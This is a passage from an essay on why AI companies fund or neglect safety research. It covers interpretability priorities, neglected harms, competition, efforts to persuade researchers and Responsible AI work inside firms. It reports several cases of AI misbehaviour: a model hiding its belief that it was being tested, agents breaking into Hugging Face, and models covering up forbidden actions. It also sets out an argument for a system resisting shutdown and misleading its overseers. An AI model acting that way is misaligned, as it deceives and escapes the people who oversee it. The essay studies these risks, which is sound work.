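The prediction about model organisms was less accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In a test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it. Anthropic also used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

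Delaney and colleagues reasoned that model organisms, which are deliberately flawed models, are too simple for a company to learn much from them about making its products more useful. They knew that researchers could test safety techniques on these models, but did not count this among the companies' incentives. However, a company benefits from this testing when it also uses the techniques to check its own products.

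Companies may now have a stronger incentive to work on multi-agent safety too. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so it was clearly responsible. Delaney and colleagues were thinking mainly of accidents between different companies' systems, but a company that runs large teams of its own agents can't share the blame with another company.

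Control had no papers in 2024, but Delaney and colleagues did not list it among the topics companies would keep neglecting. By August 2026 OpenAI was paying for a large amount of monitoring, a form of control. Recent incidents have influenced research at Anthropic as well. Two of the three studies featured under evaluation and oversight on Anthropic's *Alignment* page investigate things its own models did wrong.

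The predictions were most accurate for the most theoretical work. They were wrong where incentives changed, which happened partly because more capable models began causing real problems.

### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

A recent decision at Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell commercial motives from scientific ones. For years, the company's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

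One of the team's reasons is that models are becoming harder to monitor from the outside. Developers often look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need tools that examine a model's internal activity.

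Another reason is that AI systems have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which interpretability researchers are well placed to find out. The original goal had also proved difficult, while translating models' internal activity into text was going well.

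Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. In the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith explains that the company's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and measure progress on.

The theory of private return predicts these changes. A tool that catches misbehaviour helps a company sell its models and avoid embarrassment, while most of the benefit of a complete theory of neural networks would go to everyone else, years later. Delaney and colleagues expected research that needs years of further work to appeal less to corporate decision-makers.

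But a team that cared only about safety might have made the same choice. If dangerous systems could arrive within two or three years, a ten-year project would come too late. The old approach was also producing less than its supporters had hoped, which would be a good reason for university researchers to change course too. Nothing in the team's account suggests that executives ordered the change.

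Profit alone also doesn't easily explain the team's new direction. Making models more capable would probably have earned Anthropic more, but the team chose to look for hidden misbehaviour. The drawback is that if both companies' teams concentrate on the next 18 months, the slower work will depend more on universities and charities.

### Harms from products already in use

Critics outside the safety field accuse companies of a different kind of neglect. O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024) argued in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* that although most AI risks are hard to foresee, companies are likely to cause harm when they can profit by using their AI in ways that hurt people. Social scientists can therefore look for this kind of risk in advance by studying how a company makes money.

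Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, then examined what companies publish about such harms. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, a category that includes some of what companies call Responsible AI. The researchers divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to how many of its authors came from each.

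The companies wrote fewer papers than the universities but received more citations. After the adjustment for authorship, the five companies had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations, or 78 per paper. The universities had 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations, or 22 per paper. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. If companies neglect a topic, the whole field may therefore pay less attention to it.

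Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk once a product is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six papers covered how AI influences people's behaviour, and none of them looked at addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. Character.AI was already facing lawsuits over chatbots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

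However, the universities did little better, at 6%. Universities don't sell chatbots, so the profit motive can't explain most of this neglect. Differences between topics are more revealing, and the table compares two topics using the counts in Strauss and colleagues.

| Topic | Company papers | Share of company papers | University papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
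| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |

Companies devoted twice the share of their papers to accuracy that universities did, and about a third of the share to misinformation. Paying customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, but the victims of misinformation are usually not the company's customers. This pattern is what we would expect if companies chose research for its private return, although the numbers are small.

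The counts may also be incomplete, because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for particular words. They could have missed a study of lonely users that never used a word such as "addictive". Companies may also study harms without publishing what they find. Legal liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but it can also discourage the company from writing down what it knows, because records of harm can become evidence in court, as with model organisms.

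Later evidence suggests that the neglect of some harms extends well beyond companies. *Brainrot* (2026) found that the number of safety papers at leading AI conferences grew from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. But only 10 of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025 were about threats to mental health and thinking, such as addiction or the loss of skills.

Anthropic has done some of the missing research. Its *Societal Impacts* page describes a study in which nearly 81,000 users explained what they hope for and fear from AI. The company also gives outside researchers some data on how people use Claude, but it still decides what to release. Strauss and colleagues had complained that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy, left out business customers who build Claude into their own products.

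Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic risks. They think this philosophy has also spread to universities. OpenAI's history gives some support to the second explanation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analysed 424 of the company's web articles and 180 of its publications from 2015 to 2025. Words about safety and risk dominated both collections. Words about ethics were marginal throughout, including in the years before OpenAI had products to sell, which suggests that its early researchers brought these priorities with them.

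### Competition

Competition discourages safety research, because a company that diverts people and chips to it may fall behind. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and planned to join METR, argues that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety, since "the cost of falling behind is too high". He saw the pressure from inside a company with a better reputation for safety than most, but he was also explaining why he had left, so he had a reason to stress the problem.

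Suppose each dollar spent on safety in the worked example costs the company $1.25 instead of $1, because it also loses 25 cents of business to faster rivals. A company that cares only about profit then stops when 10/√s = 1.25, and its spending falls from $100 million to $64 million. Leaders who give outsiders' benefit a weight of one tenth stop when 12/√s = 1.25, at about $92 million. Persuaded leaders still spend more than unpersuaded ones facing the same competition, but an outsider who saw spending fall from $100 million to $92 million might conclude that persuasion had failed.

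Competition doesn't always reduce safety. Some customers prefer a safer product, and companies also compete for researchers who care about safety. The Harris School of Public Policy's *Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe* reports only that competition can reduce safety, which is consistent with cases where it does no harm.

Many observers, though, expect frontier companies to put speed ahead of safety as they race each other. Industry insiders told Mills (2026) that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). In September 2026, after the heads of rival companies had called for restraint, Martin warned in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. A rule that applied to every company would help, because no company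 would fall behind by obeying it.

Competition may also give companies a reason to talk about safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that large American companies are warning about AI risks just as cheaper Chinese models take some of their business. Regulation that made those models harder to sell would help the companies calling for it. These companies may still be right about the risks, but a company's public warnings are poor evidence of what it spends on safety research.

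### Investors and the economic cycle

Investors, who are often blamed for making companies neglect safety, can't use their votes to do so at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's share filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally be able to choose a majority of the board. The seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the other directors.

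The pressure comes from the company's need for money. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, and that its business brought in more cash than it used in the first half of 2026. That cash could pay for a lot of safety research, but the company has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, roughly six times the cash it has. It can pay for that only if sales grow enormously or investors provide more, so its leaders have to think about growth even though outside investors can't vote them out.

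Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning doesn't commit the company to spend anything. Companies list risks in such filings partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding the danger.

The state of the economy probably matters too, though there is little evidence on how. When money is short, companies would probably first cut research that offers them small or distant returns. But a slump might also free up chips for safety teams, since customers want every available chip during a boom. AI companies have grown so fast that they have hardly been through a slump. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the stock market fell far enough in November 2026 that President Trump stepped in to get Nvidia's chief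 executive reinstated. It is too early to tell whether the fall affected any company's safety budget.

### What values explain

Incentives don't fully explain how companies prioritize safety, since frontier companies sell similar products to similar customers but treat safety very differently. By Mentat's rough headcounts, OpenAI has more than 60 times as many safety staff as xAI, and although OpenAI is larger, it is not nearly 60 times larger. The beliefs of founders and senior staff are a natural explanation for much of the remaining difference.

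Anthropic published a lot of interpretability research early on, when the commercial benefits were uncertain. This also fits its founders' concern about large-scale risks. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it sometimes does good things "at substantial cost" and has a relatively strong, though still inadequate, safety culture.

Employees' values can change a company's incentives. If good researchers prefer to work for a company that takes safety seriously, even an executive who cares only about profit has a reason to fund safety research to hire them. It is then hard to say whether values or incentives caused the spending, because the incentive exists only while researchers hold those values.

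In the latest and most expensive case, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco reported on 30 November 2026 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

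Anthropic gives up income by holding back its best models while it prepares to sell shares, so the pause in releases is some evidence that its leaders will pay for safety. Self-interest could also explain the pause, since a serious accident just before the share sale might cost the company more than a few months of lost sales. It can also keep selling its existing models, and the pause doesn't have to slow research on new ones. The pause will be stronger evidence of the leaders' values if it continues after a rival releases a better model and customers begin to leave.

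## Persuading individual researchers and executives

If the values of leaders and staff affect what a company spends on safety, persuading the right people could raise that spending. The most detailed evidence on how AI researchers respond to argument predates ChatGPT. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and gave them reasons to worry about advanced AI. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations.

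### Two arguments and the objections to them

Gates began by asking whether AI would ever be able to do every job people do now, including running a company. Three quarters of the researchers said at some point in the conversation that it would, but only about a third of those expected it within 50 years. Gates then put two arguments to them.

The first argument is about alignment. Suppose an AI system runs a company, and its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers have to turn these wishes into a mathematical goal, and they don't know how to do that reliably. The argument is that a highly intelligent system will therefore fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

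Gates called the second argument "instrumental incentives". The same system might learn that some of its plans fail because people shut it off. Being switched off would stop it from reaching almost any goal, so it would have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. If it needs people's approval and they want a one-page memo, it can write one that leaves out whatever would make them refuse.

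For each argument, 55 researchers said at least once that it was valid. However, of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 58 rejected it at least once, so at least 18 must have taken both positions in the same conversation.

Many critics of the alignment argument thought developers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, or that testing would catch failures before release. Others said that designers would choose safer goals, that people have alignment problems too, or that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. The most common replies to the second argument were that designers wouldn't create such an incentive, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen researchers considered misuse a bigger problem than misalignment. The objections about testing and oversight have looked weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

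### How many changed their minds, and how many acted

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led them to do anything new at work. Eighty-two (95%) replied, an unusually high response rate.

| Question | Answered | Yes | Share of answers | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind on anything during the interview | 58 | 24 | 41% | 25% |
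| Potentially interested in alignment research | 55 | 13 | 24% | 13% |
| Lasting effect on beliefs | 82 | 42 | 51% | 43% |
| New action at work | 82 | 12 | 15% | 12% |

The first two percentages are too high, because Gates tended not to ask these questions of people who seemed unconvinced or frustrated. If none of the people who weren't asked changed their minds, the overall share who did was 25%, not 41%.

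Gates spent between 57 and 86 hours talking to the 86 people, or roughly five to seven hours for each of the 12 who reported acting. Finding people and scheduling the interviews took more time. The interviews would be a very good use of time if the actions were important, but the follow-up question covered any new action, from starting a research project to something minor. There was also no control group, and people may give generous answers to an interviewer they liked.

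A "lasting effect" on someone's beliefs doesn't necessarily mean they agreed, either. For each argument, the next table splits the 82 people who replied into those who accepted it during the interview and "everyone else", which includes a few people with no recorded view. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Response during the interview | People | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
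|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alignment argument | 47 | 21 (45%) | 9 (19%) |
| Everyone else | 35 | 21 (60%) | 3 (9%) |
| Accepted the instrumental argument | 46 | 25 (54%) | 5 (11%) |
| Everyone else | 36 | 17 (47%) | 7 (19%) |

People who accepted the alignment argument were less likely than the others to report a lasting effect, perhaps because many of them already agreed with it. They were about twice as likely to act, but people who accepted the instrumental argument were less likely to act than those who didn't. Only 12 people acted, so both differences in action could easily be due to chance, and the interviews provide no good evidence that accepting an argument leads to action.

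Interest in alignment research didn't predict action either. Of the 13 potentially interested researchers, 11 answered the follow-up, and none reported doing anything new. Even if each had the average 15% chance of acting, there was about a one in six chance that none of the 11 would, so this doesn't prove that interest is uninformative. But a persuader shouldn't count an expression of interest as a success.

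The sample is also a poor match for the influential staff who decide on corporate support. About two thirds of the researchers worked only in universities, 38 of the 97 were PhD students, and the median age was about 30. Gates did not send the follow-up to 11 people who had already agreed to share their transcripts, apparently the 11 whose interviews Gates published in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). Five of them were chosen because their opinions on safety seemed especially useful to hear. Those five were generally senior researchers at particular organisations, so the follow-up probably missed the people whose reactions would matter most here.

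### Who was receptive, and what sceptics wanted

People interested in working on alignment almost always expected very capable AI to arrive. Among those who answered, about 35% of the people who expected it wanted to work on alignment or, in a few cases, already did, compared with none of those who ruled it out. This belief could shift during a conversation. Of the 30 people who said at some point that such AI would never arrive, nine also estimated when it might.

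Researchers who had heard of AI safety were also more likely to be interested in it (37%, compared with 10% of those who hadn't), though some may have heard of it because they were already concerned. Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have more influential publications and to work at higher-ranked universities. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to persuade leading researchers, although a well-cited academic may have no say over how a company uses its chips.

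The researcher's field also seemed to matter. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, 30% of people did not accept the alignment argument, compared with 57% in computer vision. But each group had only 19 people, and the results for many other fields were erratic.

Researchers who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to be interested in working on the problem as those who didn't. Among the 50 people with answers to both questions, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested or already involved, compared with 31% of those who didn't. Gates asked the question selectively, which may have hidden a difference. But the researchers' explanations suggest that many were thinking about whether the work would suit them.

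Those who were interested usually wanted to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive to work on AI safety. Many of the others said that they had different skills and priorities, or that they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Some assumed that governments or leading AI companies were already dealing with it. A reinforcement learning researcher might therefore respond better to a small experiment showing how trained systems exploit badly chosen rewards than to an hour-long discussion of the future of humanity.

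The choice of reading material also mattered. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* found that machine-learning researchers liked a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt best and a report by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI least. Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher and Carlsmith is a philosopher, so the readers may partly have preferred authors from their own field. That can't be the whole explanation, since material by Paul Christiano, who helped develop human-feedback training, ranked only sixth of eight.

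Gates thought the relationship between the two people mattered separately from the quality of the arguments, as it does in therapy. It helped to be friendly, to know the technical subject and to have a Stanford position. Gates also warned young activists that established researchers have more settled views of the world and need a real dialogue before they change their minds. Influential staff are mostly established people, so results from PhD students may overstate how easily such staff can be persuaded.

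### Repeating the interviews on a larger scale

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to do this kind of outreach continuously. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held calls with 311 machine-learning professionals, averaging 37 minutes each. Staff discussed the risks and suggested research directions, jobs and grants that fitted each person's skills. They could also introduce participants to 41 safety experts, and 114 participants set goals for Arkose to check on later.

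Arkose emailed 200 to 500 professionals a week to ask them to talk, but only 2.3% responded. Those who did were probably more open to the subject than those who didn't, so the results are weak evidence of how a reluctant research leader would react.

About half of the callers (52%) gave feedback immediately afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of all callers if nobody else benefited. On Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, Arkose put the cost at $1,000 per call, which works out to at most about $2,500 for each person who reported moving faster.

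"Sped up" is a more modest claim than "persuaded", though. Arkose considered it a great outcome if a senior professional got involved one to three months sooner, which suggests that many would have got involved anyway. Six months after the calls, people reported various concrete actions, but Arkose published few details for privacy reasons.

Arkose closed because it couldn't raise money, and funders gave it little or no feedback. Its staff guessed that funders might have worried that clumsy outreach could put senior researchers off AI safety.

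### The proposal to persuade capabilities researchers

That worry was central to a 2022 debate about a much larger campaign. A behavioural scientist proposed recruiting researchers who make AI more capable into safety work, until most of the world's AI research was about safety. Volunteers would hold one-to-one conversations and train newcomers to do the same, so the campaign would grow exponentially. It would also try to make capabilities research less prestigious, much as working for a fossil fuel company has lost prestige despite the high pay.

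Critics doubted that AI researchers could be persuaded. More than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS in 2019, and there were hundreds of thousands to convince if engineers were included. Several prominent researchers had probably spent dozens of hours on the safety arguments without accepting them. Most researchers also had well-paid, enjoyable jobs to give up, and the safety field had too few mentors for the newcomers it already attracted.

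One critic also argued that taking people away from capabilities research would achieve little in itself. If progress in each field depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, every doubling adds the same amount. With 100 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, moving 100 people across would double the number working on safety. Capabilities research would shrink by 1%, losing only log₂(10,000/9,900), or about 0.014, of a doubling. Nearly all of the benefit would come from having more safety researchers, so a campaign might as well recruit whoever is easiest to persuade, such as students.

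A supporter replied that fewer than 1,000 people drive general AI capabilities, and that convincing them or whoever directs their research would be enough. Talking to 1,000 people for 50 minutes each would take only about 830 hours. On the same logarithmic assumption, moving 100 of them out of capabilities research would still reduce it by only 0.15 of a doubling. But this objection doesn't apply to research directors, because a persuaded director can reassign a whole team and its chips without anyone leaving the company.

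The campaign could also backfire. If a stranger tells a researcher that their work is hastening the apocalypse, the researcher will probably be less willing to listen to the next person, even one with better arguments. Talking about how powerful AI could become might encourage reckless people to build it. And if the most worried researchers quit, the least worried will be left to build the technology, a problem that persuaded researchers would avoid by staying and pressing for more safety work.

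The high response rate to Gates's follow-up suggests that careful conversations don't cause much resentment. But Gates was a knowledgeable interviewer who took care over each conversation, and at least some participants were paid. Thousands of hastily trained volunteers would probably do worse.

### Arguments and events

The same critic suggested preparing for moments when researchers would be more receptive, such as after a striking advance or an accident. Several such moments came in 2026. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that earlier warnings about AI had little effect, but that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and the break-in at Hugging Face made people more receptive. As a result, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in September, the news spread much further than news of earlier resignations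 had. Lambert is mainly describing the public, and researchers may have reacted differently.

Earlier events seem to have had little effect on the average researcher's views. According to Fortune (2026), the median respondent to a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the same median for a 2023 survey, although ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters about AI risk had come out between the two surveys. People often answer such questions with round numbers, so smaller changes in opinion might not have moved the median.

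University College London polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks. When asked what worried them most, just 3% mentioned existential risks.

Many leading AI researchers were worried well before the Hugging Face break-in. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. The 25 were not a random sample, and they answered different questions from those in the London poll,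 so comparing the two doesn't show whether researchers became more worried.

Some of them found the decisive evidence in their own experiments. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that his team could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes and wondering how to alert people. OpenAI kept developing such models for the next three years. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

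Pachocki's case suggests that even a very senior person's new belief may take years to affect what a company does. He may have pressed for safety inside the company during that time without outsiders seeing it. Axios says the break-in made such fears concrete and prompted OpenAI's partial pause, although OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct response. By then, researchers had also begun to act together, including through a July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, which Fortune reported was signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies.

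Events don't move everyone to act either. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, observes that it is now hard to find a concrete task that researchers are confident AI won't manage soon. Some readily agree that AI will surpass people at every cognitive task, yet seem to carry on as before.

Studies that test arguments have trouble reaching people who disagree. At a public talk on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50% before the speaker began. That was ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023, so the before-and-after survey couldn't show much about persuading sceptics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts from universities and industry how various safety arguments shifted their views. A changed survey answer is even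 less like a decision at work than a reply to Gates six months later.

Arguments and events probably persuade people best together. In 2022, some sceptics told Gates that they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. The incidents of 2026 provided such examples, and people who already knew the arguments could explain why a break-in by AI agents was more than an ordinary software fault. Staff at frontier companies who are already worried may gain little from another general argument about risk, and more from a specific proposal that they can take to a budget meeting soon after an incident.

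### Executives

None of these projects tried to persuade a group of executives and then checked what they did. Gates's sample included one chief executive and one head of research, but the published results don't report their answers separately. Wang and colleagues heard that a conference had inspired one chief executive to support Responsible AI, but that is a single anecdote.

Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies corporate behaviour, surveyed 105 executives in April 2026 on their views of the risks and benefits of adopting AI. Seventy-five held top posts such as chief executive or finance director, and the rest were board members or other senior managers. Just Capital didn't test whether any argument could change their minds. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has invited staff at six frontier companies to take an anonymous survey on how their employers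 handle risk. The responses could show how concern varies inside those companies, but not what caused it.

An experiment could brief a randomly chosen half of the executives and compare what both halves later gave to safety research. Suppose 15% of the briefed executives acted, as in Gates's follow-up, and 5% of the others acted without a briefing. Researchers would need about 140 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer people than that set research budgets at the frontier companies, and those at the same company would influence one another. Evidence about persuading them must therefore come mostly from individual cases, in which people inside the company can say who changed their mind and what they did next.

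## Turning agreement into staff, time and money

The fullest accounts of how employees win resources inside companies come from Responsible AI staff, whom researchers have interviewed repeatedly since 2019. Wang and colleagues' study dealt most directly with success. Its 16 interviewees were ten scientists or engineers, four managers or executives, and two people who worked on products.

What interviewees said had motivated their employers fell into six groups: external cues (such as publicity), regulation, organisational factors (such as funding), company success, culture and individuals, and ease. Interviewees had seen all six help, but each also had drawbacks.

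### What worked, and how it backfired

Fear of bad press came up in every interview. Six people found it useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready for meetings, and one called pointing to such failures "the most effective thing". Some took their examples from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. But the social media company that kept quiet about its Responsible AI work was also afraid to put anything in place that outsiders might notice. Fear of publicity can therefore push a company toward work that outsiders can't check. Good press had much less effect, with the notable exception of one organisation that had won an ethics award and wanted to live up to it.

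Nearly all the interviewees said that regulation had helped, mainly because companies fear large fines. Some companies did more than the law required, either to prepare for stricter rules or to convince regulators that such rules weren't needed. But some laws make it harder to check whether a product treats men and women equally, because they forbid companies to collect or use the data on gender that this requires. One interviewee's team recorded people's pronouns instead. Another interviewee said that unclear rules left companies unsure whether investigating a problem would create legal risk.

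Employees can rarely change how their company is funded, but they can attach a request to something it already supports. One interviewee in finance made the most progress by linking Responsible AI to executives' environmental commitments. Two small companies used outside grants to pay for longer projects on fairness. But this kind of support depends on the economy. Interviewees had more resources in good years, and three said hiring pauses had left colleagues too busy for Responsible AI. This is some evidence that a slump would reduce safety budgets too.

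Many interviewees presented their work as good for business. When a team wanted as much data as possible, one interviewee told them that people would share more if the product were easier to understand. Three said that the best pitch combines a number with a story about a user's experience, although many found the number harder to produce. Others argued that their company could stand out from rivals that had publicly cut their Responsible AI teams. But there is no agreed standard for what counts as responsible, so a company can compete on claims alone. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Practitioners in many of these studies thought that arguments from profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

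Easy requests got further than hard ones. An employee of a small healthcare company made a Responsible AI improvement while the company was switching to new hardware anyway. The social media company used "time-boxes", in which a product team delays its launch by a fixed number of weeks and has to show only that it is working on the problem. Teams accept the delay more readily because they know when it will end, but the product can still launch with the problem unsolved. Asking only for what is easy also limits what staff can achieve. One interviewee accepted such compromises but admitted that "you're never going to reach the radical thing that you want to reach".

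All of this rests on people's own explanations of their successes, and some of the companies might have acted anyway. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments. The interviews are a good source of tactics to try, but they can't show which one works best.

### How far one executive's support goes

Interviewees told Wang and colleagues that senior people have some, but not full, power to make Responsible AI a higher priority. One person wanting this had been enough when that person was powerful enough, when the company was hierarchical, or when it was small and its leaders were united. An employee of an electronics company with more than 50,000 staff described the first two conditions, and someone at a hiring company with no more than 100 described the last. These conditions are plausible, but two people's experience is weak evidence for a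 general rule.

The chief executive who found inspiration at a conference had attended FAccT, an academic meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Wang and colleagues treat this as a lucky accident and suggest making such accidents more likely by bringing more people from companies to these conferences. But they don't report any new post, budget or product change that followed.

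Executives can also have personal reasons to withhold support. One interviewee said that they may not want to set a precedent that others will hold them to, or may resist because an earlier attempt didn't work. Winning support for a badly planned project could therefore make the next request harder.

Support from leaders helps ethics teams a great deal. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 AI ethics staff at eight companies between February and July 2023. Participants from several companies said particular leaders had given their teams money and staff, which let them work with more product teams and build expensive datasets. Sympathetic executives also pushed for fixes that product leaders opposed. But these teams knew their position was fragile. One participant said their work could be "wiped out overnight", and several participants lost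 their jobs in layoffs before or after the interviews.

A small company may be easier to persuade, and the founder of a 50-person company can reassign an engineer in an afternoon. But Deng and colleagues found that startups had more trouble than large companies supporting Responsible AI, because the pressure to survive left little time for anything else.

### Why agreement often changes little

Most people in technology companies don't openly oppose this work. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on or studied AI ethics in industry. They generally found product teams friendly and willing to help, but launch deadlines, goals that nobody could measure, and constant reorganisations got in the way.

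Product managers were under pressure to launch. One interviewee said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams would tell her they had no time for them before launch. Product teams also tended to ask for advice late, sometimes after training the model, when changes were hardest to make.

Companies judge teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff had few convincing numbers of their own. A doctoral student interning at a large company had to look for proof that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing down how people used it, but he never saw evidence strong enough to win that argument. When another interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer.

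The same intern had three bosses in three months. Reorganisations like this break up the personal relationships that ethics staff depend on. Some product managers don't know that such staff exist. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies about this, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a Responsible AI team at their company.

Where no rule requires a team to fix a problem before launch, somebody has to object, and may risk a promotion by doing so. One interviewee, called Dave in the study, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to have to become a whistleblower there one day, with no protection. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who often felt a stronger duty to speak up.

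Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling, a gap between what an organisation says it does and what happens in practice. Sometimes a company announces a policy and hardly anyone follows it. Sometimes staff follow the policy, but it doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, a company might test every model for bias, as its rules require, and then launch them all whatever the tests find. This second kind of decoupling is harder to detect from outside, because the company can point to real staff and real test reports.

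Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem has little effect on the product team, but a fix may delay the launch or remove a feature. A scientist who joined a major project three months before launch recalled the message from the product side as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. In a dispute over a generative AI product, ethics staff wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team kept the feature, which it wanted to sell, and accepted restrictions on other parts of the system.

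Product teams were most likely to give way when ethics staff could point to the law, to product quality or to a crisis. One participant said a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can overrule any number of unhappy executives. Crises gave ethics staff more power for a while, and one engineer's emergency work on sensitive content grew into a broader project. Without such a reason, ethics staff could do little. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix made if it clearly hurt the product and the company faced no near-term legal risk.

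Companies' incentives help explain this. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Their employers most often measured them on work that brought in revenue. Eleven did Responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews.

Volunteering sometimes led to paid posts. In several cases, a company created a full-time team after volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch. But a company can also use volunteers to save money. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues was continuing some of this work as a volunteer after the company laid off a senior ethics employee.

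### More posts, but still little priority

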